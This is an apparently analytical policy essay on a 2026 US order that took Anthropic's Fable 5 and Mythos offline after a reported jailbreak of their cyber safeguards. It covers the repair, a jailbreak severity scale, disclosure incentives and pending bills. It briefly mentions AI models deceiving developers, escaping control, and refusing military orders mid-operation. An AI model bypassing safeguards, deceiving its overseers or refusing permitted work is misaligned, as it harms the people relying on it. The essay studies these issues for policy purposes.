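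Commerce Secretary Lutnick then called Amodei, at Trump's direction, to say that a letter was coming. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required Anthropic, under threat of civil and criminal penalties, to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. Under export law, giving a foreign national access to a controlled technology inside the United States counts as exporting it, so the rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

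The shutdown was deliberate. A US official told Axios for *How the world's top AI models were revived* that Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realizing the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

Export controls exist to keep technology from foreign adversaries, and no administration had used them against an AI model already on public sale. Four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick on June 18 that they understood the directive to be an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a license for a particular item, without first making a general rule (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They cited a provision on military intelligence uses and asked what facts supported a finding under it. They also asked whether other public models had the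 same capability, and whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because the rules behind it were not written for models that people use over the internet.

### How serious the flaw was

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, Anthropic wrote that the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all found the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the single demonstration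 of an exploit.

Outside experts mostly agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with what the report contained. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders need AI to answer. On June 14 more than a hundred security and technology executives, including some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration to lift the order. In their letter, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), they claimed that the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it" and that other leading models had the same weakness. Some signers' employers had a stake in getting the models back. Google, for example, invests in Anthropic,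 sells its models through Google Cloud and is a Glasswing partner.

Anthropic's comparison showed how little the jailbreak had produced, but the administration was worried about how much more someone might get out of the same model once its safeguards had a hole. One official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos. Anthropic had encouraged the administration's worry in April by saying publicly that Mythos was too dangerous to release. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, thought the government might be overreacting but held Anthropic partly responsible because of that statement.

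In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz proposed an experiment that could have settled much of this. It would use real, unpatched code in which Mythos had exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. People who did not know where the flaw was would attack the code with each model, using Amazon's method on Fable 5. If they did no better with Fable 5, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic's published comparison is a weaker test because it covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, which were easy ones. The US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once the issue clearly needed attention, but gave no results and did not say whether the tests came before the order.

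The flaw may not have been the only reason for the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, quotes a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The evidence for this is not public, and Anthropic said the White House never raised the suspicion with the company.

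### How the models came back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by June 14. The first round of talks ended two days later with the controls still in place. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, took part in detailed sessions with government specialists on how the models behave under stress. The talks eventually included CAISI, the NSA, the Treasury and two White House offices.

According to the US official, Anthropic arrived wanting to show that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA told the company that its changes were not good enough, and it made more. Anthropic did not mention a rejection in its account, and said that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true if CAISI thought the safeguards were strong overall but the first repair was inadequate. Neither account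 comes from CAISI, though, and both the official and Anthropic had reason to present the talks favorably.

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. In his letter, Lutnick credited the company with "significant progress". Axios reported that other agencies had by then decided that Fable 5 could safely return, but that the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet agreed. The Pentagon, which had blacklisted Anthropic, therefore had a say in whether the company could sell its main product to the public.

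The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. The executive order signed in June ruled out mandatory licensing.

### The repair and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how many more.

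Classifiers cannot reliably distinguish a defender looking for a bug from an attacker looking for the same bug. Anthropic therefore sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, which explains the extra false alarms. The company calls this extra blocking a safety margin, and it had already made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon method got around the block on some of these probably harmless requests but not on dangerous ones. If so, the fix mostly blocked routine tasks for legitimate users. Anthropic adjusted its safeguards again on September 1, when it released an upgraded model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

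### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Officials and developers had no common way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, Anthropic drafted one soon after the relaunch. It scores a jailbreak on four points:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different attack tasks it works on.
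- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the method.

The combined score gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if the formula understates the danger, but they cannot lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0, whatever its other scores.

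Under that last rule, a jailbreak's score depends heavily on what it is compared with. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same logic, if weaker models could match everything in Amazon's report, the finding that led to Fable 5 being taken offline would probably rate CJS-0.

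A government might reject that result if it thought the same method could reach more dangerous capabilities. It might also object to a developer grading flaws in its own product. CNAS proposed a similar four-part assessment in June, but under its version CAISI and the NSA would receive reports, reproduce the attack and test it on other developers' models. Those tests would have answered the main factual question in June, which was whether Fable 5 was any worse than its rivals. Anthropic's version remains a proposal, though the company has opened a program for outside researchers to report jailbreaks in Fable 5.

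### The four commitments

When the controls ended, Anthropic also made four commitments to the government. Some of them extended nearly two years of existing cooperation.

| Commitment | What Anthropic promised | Public evidence that it has followed through |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | Let government partners test major new models and their safeguards before broad release, with Anthropic staff to help | Unconfirmed for models released since June |
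| Sharing information on safeguards | Notify officials of significant jailbreaks and misuse, let them test new safeguards, share threat reports before publication, and join the government's vulnerability clearinghouse | CAISI tested the June repair; the rest is unconfirmed |
| Joint research | Provide dedicated teams, computing power and testing expertise | Unconfirmed |
| A common standard | Work toward a voluntary security and evaluation standard for all frontier developers | Partly: Anthropic published the draft severity scale and signed the White House's joint commitment in September |

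Of Anthropic's promises, only the work on a common standard has produced much that outsiders can see. Anthropic may well have kept the others, but early testing and threat reports usually leave no public trace. CAISI's test of the June repair is weak evidence that Anthropic will cooperate in future, because it needed approval at the time and could hardly have refused.

Anthropic's early-access promise, made in a blog post, covers models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. Anthropic did not say who decides whether a model meets that description. The company could reasonably argue that a modest upgrade does not, and an official who disagreed would have no contract or statute to cite.

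### Effects on others

The shutdown interrupted safety work as well as business. Glasswing partners, who had been using Mythos to find and fix vulnerabilities, lost access to it for at least two weeks. Mowshowitz pointed out that the ban on foreign nationals also shut out the UK AISI, which had tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The AISI was one of the organizations best able to look for weak safeguards beyond the one that prompted the order.

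Ordinary customers' automated work stopped partway through tasks, and some companies switched to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Politicians in France and Britain took the episode as proof that their countries should not depend on technology that the US government can switch off. A Deutsche Bank analyst quoted in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) warned that lasting restrictions would hurt American technology companies.

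Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the preview began on June 26 with about 20 organizations. OpenAI complied but publicly objected to making such a process the long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders.

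OpenAI tied the delay to the executive order and its unfinished framework, not to Amazon's report. It also said that Sol, one of the three GPT-5.6 models, had not reached OpenAI's "Cyber Critical" threshold. Fortune (2026) reported that in tests on Firefox and Chrome, Sol found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one. The White House might have asked for a slower release anyway, but OpenAI was negotiating while a government order kept a competitor's models offline, which must have made the request harder to refuse.

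The limits ended in early July. Axios reported that a White House official disputed that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", saying companies do not need one. The public release followed on July 9. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "collaborative back and forth" that had led to "many changes" and praised the government's technical ability.

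### Punishment for sharing, or pressure that worked

Many critics thought the order would lead developers to tell the government less. A lawyer who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government asked why a developer would want to collaborate if officials could take such drastic action on results the developer believed were inaccurate. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, also expected the order to discourage openness. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5, told it the launch date and published an unflattering British result, yet the company got only 90 minutes' notice.

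However, the information that led to the order came from Amazon. Nothing public indicates that officials used what Anthropic had shown them in pre-release testing. A developer might conclude that talking to CAISI is safe enough and that the risk comes from what its partners find. It could then restrict outside testing or ask testers for confidentiality, which would also be bad for safety. Companies that find flaws may also hesitate to report them. Amazon's employees joked that their company had "snitched", and its report put a very large investment at risk.

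Supporters of the order can point out that Anthropic was arguing on June 12 that the flaw was minor, but by June 30 it had a repair that satisfied two demanding government testers and had made new commitments. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had fixed the flaw or paused access at once, and called the company "overly confident". Lawfare also criticized Anthropic for needlessly antagonizing the White House with its public statement.

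The pressure probably produced a faster and stricter repair. But Anthropic already had Amazon's report and might have fixed the flaw anyway. An official deadline of a few days would have shown whether it was willing to. The value of the repair also depends on how dangerous the flaw was, and the public evidence for a serious danger is weak.

Neither view fully explains why the order covered Mythos 5. Glasswing partners already had it without its cyber safeguards, so a jailbreak would have given them nothing new. Blocking it makes more sense if officials were worried about who was using the model, as the NSA had been before the launch. Mythos 5 was also the first model to return, and only for organizations in the United States, which fits this explanation. If foreign access was the main concern, improving Fable 5's classifiers could not have fully resolved it.

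## The case for protecting safety channels by law

A developer that watched the events of March and June 2026 might reasonably decide to tell the government less. People who want Congress to insulate safety channels hope to remove the reasons for that decision. Their argument has four premises:

1. Developers usually learn of a model's dangers before the government does.
2. Developers share less when they expect sharing to hurt them.
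3. A quarrel over a contract does not make a model less dangerous.
4. A government can keep its safety channels separate from its other dealings with a developer.

If all four hold, a government has no good reason to let a contract dispute disrupt a safety channel, and would lose information it still needs by doing so.

### How well the premises hold

Developers learn first about anything that happens inside the company, such as a model deceiving its engineers months before release, but they have less of an advantage once outsiders can use the model. Amazon's researchers found the flaw that led to the June order, and British government testers had already made progress toward a broader jailbreak. A law that protected only developers' own reports would leave unprotected much of the information officials need.

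The evidence that developers share less when sharing is risky is too weak to support the argument for legal protection. Many commentators predicted a chilling effect after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, but mostly on things other than sharing safety information. The R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem* predicted lost investment and more spending on political favor. Nada Sanders, a supply-chain scholar quoted in Northeastern University's *Anthropic supply chain risk designation could chill innovation, experts say*, thought companies might hesitate to build safety guardrails that could shut them out of government markets. Neither prediction concerned incident reports or testing. No public evidence shows that officials used Anthropic's confidential disclosures against it in either dispute, and the company promised to share more after the June order.

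That promise is weak evidence against a chilling effect, though. A company under pressure may give officials whatever they ask for but stay quiet about what they don't know to ask for, and outsiders would see only the cooperation.

The premise about contract quarrels is nearly self-evident, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling complicates it. The majority treated Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, together with its safety training, as evidence about whether the product would work when needed. A dispute can also show that a company is careless or dishonest, which testers should know. But a government that trusts a company less has more reason to test its models, so the premise supports continued testing even if the Pentagon is right about the facts. It does not support the stronger claim that officials should ignore the results.

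CAISI's partnership with Anthropic survived the blacklisting, which suggests that a government can keep safety cooperation separate from a conflict with a developer. But the National Nuclear Security Administration paused its work with the company's models, so in 2026 that separation depended on how each agency interpreted a presidential order.

### A simple disclosure model

Suppose a company has found a weakness in its own model and must decide whether to tell the government. It reports if

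B + dP > qC

Here B is the benefit of the government's help, d is the chance that someone catches the company hiding the problem, and P is the penalty for being caught. The terms that weigh against reporting are q, the chance that the report is used against the company, and C, the harm that would cause.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that B is $2 million, d is 20%, P is $10 million and C is $20 million. The left side is then $4 million, and the company reports as long as q is below 20%. While the company is on good terms with the government, it puts q at 10%, the chance that officials will restrict the model because of the weakness itself. Then a contract dispute breaks out, and the company sees a further 20% chance that someone will use the report as leverage.

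| Situation | q | B + dP | qC | Does the company report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good relations | 10% | $4m | $2m | Yes |
| Contract dispute | 30% | $4m | $6m | No |
| Dispute, with a use restriction that cuts the added risk to 5% | 15% | $4m | $3m | Yes |
| Dispute, with the penalty tripled instead | 30% | $8m | $6m | Yes |
| Good relations, but a finding so serious that officials will almost certainly act | 90% | $4m | $18m | No |

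The weakness is as dangerous during the dispute as before it, but the company stops reporting. A dispute can also lower B. If the agency that would have helped stops working with the company, B falls to zero and the company reports only when q is below 10%. The size of C matters even more. If officials can take a company's main product off the market, C might be $200 million instead of $20 million, and then a q of just over 2% is enough to stop the company from reporting.

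In this example, tripling the penalty works about as well as the use restriction, so someone who opposes insulation can fairly argue that Congress should punish concealment more harshly instead. But harsher penalties work only if d is high enough, and d is low for problems that only a few employees know about.

The last row weakens the case for insulation. When a finding is very serious, q is high because officials ought to act on it. A use restriction that still let them act would not change the company's decision. With these numbers, changing it would take a penalty of more than $80 million. Insulation therefore mainly leads companies to report moderate problems and near misses they would otherwise withhold. For the worst findings, governments need to impose a legal duty to report and have a good chance of catching violators.

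The model leaves out a lot, including that companies can report late or vaguely and that some managers will report a danger because they think it's right. Nobody has estimated q for any AI developer. The model also depends on what the company believes q to be, so a government that has never misused a report can still lose reports if it looks as if it might misuse them.

### The aviation reporting system

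American aviation faced this problem in the 1970s. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from a pilots' association, traces the solution to a 1974 airline crash, after which investigators found that people in the system had not been sharing information. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and punishes violations, set up a voluntary reporting program in April 1975. But according to Plane & Pilot's *The NASA Report*, people were sometimes reluctant to report mistakes to the government because they feared being accused of breaking a rule. So that August the FAA agreed that NASA, which has no power over pilots' licenses, would receive the reports. The FAA still funds the resulting program, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

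Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a form with an identification strip. NASA first screens the report for crimes and accidents. If it finds neither, staff can contact the reporter with questions before they stamp the strip with the time and return it as a receipt, keeping no copy. They then delete all identifying information and pass urgent hazards to the FAA. The FAA has promised not to seek the reports, and a federal regulation bars it from using them, "or information derived therefrom", in enforcement.

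The receipt is valuable because the FAA may learn of the same mistake from someone else. In that case it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
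- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot should have known about it.

The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA refers evidence of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to crash investigators, and the FAA receives both with the names still attached.

NASA has received well over a million reports since 1976, and according to the FAA it has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. Pilots often file to get the waiver, as AOPA notes, so the number of reports does not measure how dangerous flying is. But their filing for that reason is evidence that people with something to lose respond to legal protection. Nobody has yet tested this part of the argument for insulation on AI developers.

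Aviation's reporting system would need large changes to work for AI. Anonymity protects one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, and almost any useful description of an incident would identify the developer. A reporting system for AI would instead have to restrict how reports can be used. Aviation also excludes accidents from protection, whereas many AI incident reports would describe the equivalent of an accident. The closest parallel is therefore with reports of near misses and weak safeguards. No AI agency now has NASA's independence from enforcement, because CAISI shares a boss with the export-control office.

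### What legal protection would consist of

Supporters of insulation can choose among several devices, which work on different parts of the problem.

Confidentiality limits who sees a report, but some officials with good reason to read it also buy AI or grant licenses, so a developer also needs limits on how the report is used. A sensible restriction would let officials act on the danger described in the report but forbid them to use the report in a contract negotiation, a supplier ban or an unrelated license decision. Violations would be hard to prove, because an official who has read about a weak safeguard cannot forget it and can ask somebody else to find the same weakness. A ban on using information derived from the report helps, but the developer would still have to show where the official got the idea.

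Use restrictions also do not cover information from other sources. Even a perfect restriction covering everything Anthropic told CAISI would not have stopped the June order, which began with Amazon's report.

Using separate staff for safety testing makes misuse less likely. Testers would not work on contracts or export licenses or report to anyone who does, and a log would record who opened each file. But few people understand both frontier models and weapons, so keeping them out of other decisions wastes their expertise. A real warning may also take longer to reach someone who can act on it.

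An agreement can outlast a canceled contract if it says so, just as commercial contracts often state that a duty of secrecy survives the end of a deal. A separate testing agreement with a fixed term would not depend on a purchase, unlike the Pentagon's own tests of Claude. CAISI's agreements are already separate from purchasing but have no fixed term. A fixed term would be easy to enforce for secrecy but harder for testing, because a court can't make reluctant officials test a model well.

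Rules on emergency action mainly reduce C, the damage a report can do. A duty to give notice and reasons would require officials to tell the developer in writing what they had found and, where time allowed, give it a chance to fix the problem. In June Anthropic reported receiving only verbal evidence and a 90-minute deadline. Courts can then test whether the stated reasons are the real ones, as Judge Lin did when she found retaliation. But judges often defer to the executive on national security, and a company can lose weeks of sales before a court rules.

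### Tesla's removal from a crash investigation

On March 23, 2018, Walter Huang died when his Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, with its Autopilot driving system engaged. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes but does not regulate carmakers. It made Tesla a party to its investigation of the crash. A party supplies technical help and sees evidence early, and in return accepts limits on what it may say in public.

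The NTSB criticized Tesla for posting statements about the crash and publicly blaming the driver. On April 11 the board told Tesla that it was removing the company as a party to the investigation. Tesla maintained that it had withdrawn, and *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation* (Korosec, 2018) described this as a move to preempt the removal. *NTSB removes Tesla as a party in its probe of Autopilot crash* (Business Insurance) quoted a statement in which Tesla objected that its agreement with the board kept it from telling the public about Autopilot, a restriction it believed "fundamentally affects public safety negatively". Fortune (2018) reported that Tesla also accused the board of being "more concerned with press headlines than actually promoting safety" and planned to complain to Congress.

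This case is difficult for supporters of insulation because the board already had most of what they ask for. It bought nothing from Tesla, could not fine it and had no contract to use as leverage. Their relationship still broke down over the confidentiality rule that was supposed to protect the investigation. Rules that shield a channel from outside disputes do not help when the dispute is about the channel itself.

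Still, the damage was limited. Tesla risked losing early access to what investigators found, according to Reuters' *Tesla, NTSB clash over Autopilot investigation* (2018). In a statement reproduced by AutoConnectedCar (2018), the board said that it still expected Tesla to answer requests for data about the crash, and that the company remained a party to investigations of two other crashes. An AI law could likewise make a developer's access to government findings depend on good behavior, while requiring the developer to report regardless.

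Tesla's complaint about secrecy also has some merit. A company is at a disadvantage if it cannot speak publicly while officials criticize it or leak information. Anthropic published its account of the June order within hours, which a strict confidentiality rule might have prevented. Any such rule should also bind officials, and should let a developer respond to public accusations and warn its users.

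### The bills before Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most developed attempt to put these channels into law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. The bill would require frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing one had occurred. Such incidents include stolen model weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If people were in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Larger developers would also have to summarize the risks of their internal use of models, normally every three months. Failing to report could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

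The bill protects these reports only partly. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would receive them confidentially and limit access to staff who need to know. But the reporting section does not restrict how reports are used, so an official with a legitimate reason to read one could apparently also use it in a dispute. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports too. The bill exempts outside evaluators' assessments from public-records requests, but not incident reports. In the disclosure model, the bill raises P a great deal but does much less about q.

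The bill's protections are stronger where the government wants to stop a model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes an emergency power for the Commerce Secretary that comes with written findings, expiry dates and a hearing at which the Secretary has the burden of proof. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, would instead require the government to go to court first.

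| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Compute line of 10²⁵, with a $500 million revenue test |
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary, by order | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| Harm required | Imminent risk of 50-plus deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Much the same |
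| Notice | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent | The department must make its case to the court |
| Duration | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, renewable on a fresh finding | 45 days |
| Other agencies | Cannot restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk | Cannot suspend a model |
| Outside evaluators | Need a government license | Register with the department and certify themselves |

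Under either bill, officials would have struggled to justify the June order as an emergency measure, because the public evidence about Fable 5's flaw pointed to far less than $1 billion in damage. But the FRONTIER Act's limit on other federal action covers only action taken on catastrophic-risk grounds. The June order relied on export law, and officials could probably argue that an order about foreign access falls outside the limit. A supplier ban like the Pentagon's would almost certainly fall outside it. The bill's time limits might not have helped either, because Fable 5 was offline for less than three weeks and a 45-day order could have done the same damage. The duty to give notice and a chance to fix the flaw would have helped Anthropic more.

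Critics of Anthropic's draft thought it protected developers too much. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell it to weigh the harm of not issuing one. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI without letting the Commerce Department set its own standards.

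Hashim read the draft as the work of a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch" and now focused on protecting itself. Anthropic's experience explains the court requirement, and the company had good evidence that officials could misuse an emergency power. But the requirement would also slow down an official with a sound reason to act, and there may not be time for a contested hearing once a model has escaped its developer's control. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary acts first and then has to defend the decision. That order seems better suited to real emergencies, provided that the hearing takes place within days.

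Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company will rewrite the draft's wording on state laws, which its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded was "not precise enough". Cimino described the draft, which Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices, as a translation of ideas the company had promoted for months. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what the bill contains.

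Other bills would give the government more power. A House "kill switch" bill would authorize it to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Compulsory testing would prevent a developer from withdrawing during a dispute. It could also give the government new leverage, because the department could keep a model off the market by testing it slowly. A testing law should therefore also set deadlines for the government.

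None of these bills is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. Passing one would still leave some questions open. Commenting on a different proposal, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) warned that "critical safety incident" may be hard to define, since officials still lack a settled definition under a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks.

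### Would a determined president obey?

Skeptics reply that legal protection fails when a developer most needs it. Officials who announced a boycott of Anthropic without statutory authority might also ignore a use restriction.

Judge Lin blocked both the boycott and the government-wide ban. Anthropic won that ruling under general constitutional and administrative law, without any statute written for safety channels. A law protecting those channels would give a company a clearer claim. It would also improve on the June 2 executive order, which creates no rights a developer can enforce.

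A statute also affects people other than the president. To misuse a test result, the government needs a tester to hand it over, a lawyer to approve its use and an official to sign off. Each of them can refuse more easily by pointing to a law than by citing good practice. The law could keep reports coming even if officials sometimes broke it, because the company in the example above reports whenever q is below 20%.

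The objection applies much more strongly to neglect than to misuse. A court can forbid an agency to use a report in a contract dispute, but it can do little if the agency stops reading the reports. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary who receives them, and a Secretary who lost interest in the work could appoint someone equally uninterested.

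## The case for leaving governments free to use their full powers

A rule strong enough to stop an official from misusing a safety report may also stop an official with a good reason to act on it. People who would leave governments free to use all their powers worry more about that cost. They argue that:

- a military cannot depend on a supplier whose terms may fail it in war;
- officials who learn of a danger must be able to act on it;
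- elected governments answer for security, and companies do not;
- protected channels let companies escape penalties by reporting early;
- pressure gets repairs that goodwill does not.

Few people have made all of these arguments together, and most of the public debate has been about military purchasing, not safety channels. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, has given the fullest first-hand account.

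### Emil Michael's account

*Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, by the military blogger CDR Salamander (2026), partially transcribes Michael's interview on the *Ruthless* podcast. Michael said he took over the Pentagon's AI work six months into his job, read the contracts, and found "25 pages of restrictions". By his account, these barred the military from using AI for battlefield management or for defense against a missile attack. He told Anthropic that the Pentagon would use its models lawfully but make its own decisions, as it does with aircraft from Boeing or Lockheed: "You don't tell me where I can fly a plane to."

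Michael then put scenarios to the company. In one, a drone swarm approached a base where a thousand soldiers were asleep, and he recalls Anthropic's leaders saying they could work on that. In another, the military had two minutes to shoot down a Chinese hypersonic missile, and he says the leaders told him to call them. He says Anthropic later denied this, but that 20 people in the room heard it.

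Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in a meeting on December 4, 2025, that it would have to call in real time for an exception to one of the company's red lines. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described his declaration in its August order. Judge Lin treated the leaders' statement as an offer to allow exceptions, and she found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

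Michael's alarm grew after the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked Palantir, whose software the Pentagon uses, whether Claude had played a part in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a possible threat to their access. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, quotes Michael wondering what would happen if "some refusal happened for the next fight" and left American forces at risk. Michael raised this concern with Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders realized how much they depended on one company.

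Michael did not at first want to blacklist Anthropic. Breaking Defense reported that before relations broke down, he made no threats and said he hoped the company would succeed, though he thought the government's existing safeguards should be enough. In March he said he wanted the same terms with every major developer because "I need redundancy". SecurityWeek quoted him telling a podcast that he needed a partner on autonomous weapons who was "not going to wig out in the middle".

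CDR Salamander, who served at NATO's headquarters in Kabul, compared Anthropic's terms to the limits that allied governments placed on their troops in Afghanistan. He recalled that planners might have 2,500 soldiers in a district but be able to send only 100 into combat. Commanders who have worked under such rules have good reason to dislike them in software. But Anthropic had agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions before the talks failed, so the 25 pages are a better explanation for Michael's decision to reopen the contract than for the blacklisting.

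### Depending on one supplier

Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, responded to the fear of dependence by telling the D.C. Circuit that the government can just not buy the model if it doesn't meet the government's needs, Bloomberg Government reported.

In early 2026 the Pentagon could not switch AI suppliers quickly. Until shortly before the break, Claude was the only AI model authorized for classified settings, and the military kept using it during the war with Iran, including to help identify targets. Even by September, the Pentagon had moved only about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers, Michael said in Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026). A buyer that depends this heavily on one supplier is right to worry, whatever it thinks of the supplier's motives.

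The worry supports finding more suppliers, which the Pentagon did, but it is a weaker argument for the clause that Michael demanded. Anthropic's usage policy was only a contract term, and the company had no technical means of enforcing it or seeing how the Pentagon used Claude. Breaking it might have led to a lawsuit, but it would not have shut down a missile defense system. A refusal trained into the model could do real harm in battle, but signing an "all lawful uses" clause would not remove it.

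Michael also raised the model's training. In Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk*, he objects to a company whose policy preferences are "baked into the model". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, accepted that the Pentagon might not want to work with a particular contractor. But he argued that every large language model has guardrails and makes things up, so either all of them are supply-chain risks or none are. The Pentagon can reply that Anthropic had refused its terms. That is a reason to choose another supplier, but that supplier's model may also refuse an order at the wrong moment, and the Pentagon can only find out by testing it.

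### Acting on a danger

An official who waits for proof that a model is dangerous may get it from an attack. Suppose that p is the chance that a reported danger is real, L the loss if it is real and the model stays available, and K the cost of withdrawing the model. Withdrawal is worthwhile if

pL > K

If L were $1 billion and K were $50 million, to use invented figures, the official should act whenever p is above 5%. With p just above 5%, about 19 out of 20 withdrawals would turn out to be unnecessary, but the rule would still be sound, just as buying insurance is sound even if the house doesn't burn down. An order can therefore be reasonable even if the developer later shows that the danger was small. This is probably the best defense of the June order.

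The usual objection is that such orders discourage reporting. If R is the value of the safety information the government loses because developers who have seen such an order report less, the official should act only if pL is greater than K + R. An R of $100 million raises the threshold from 5% to 15%. When p is between those two figures, the official would do better to ask for a repair first.

Supporters of state discretion can reply, correctly, that nobody knows how large R is and that developers have an interest in exaggerating it. But R depends partly on how officials behave. An order with written evidence and a few days to respond probably reduces future cooperation less than one with a 90-minute deadline. Where the danger is severe, pL will be much larger than K + R, so officials could take R into account and still act.

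### Who answers for security

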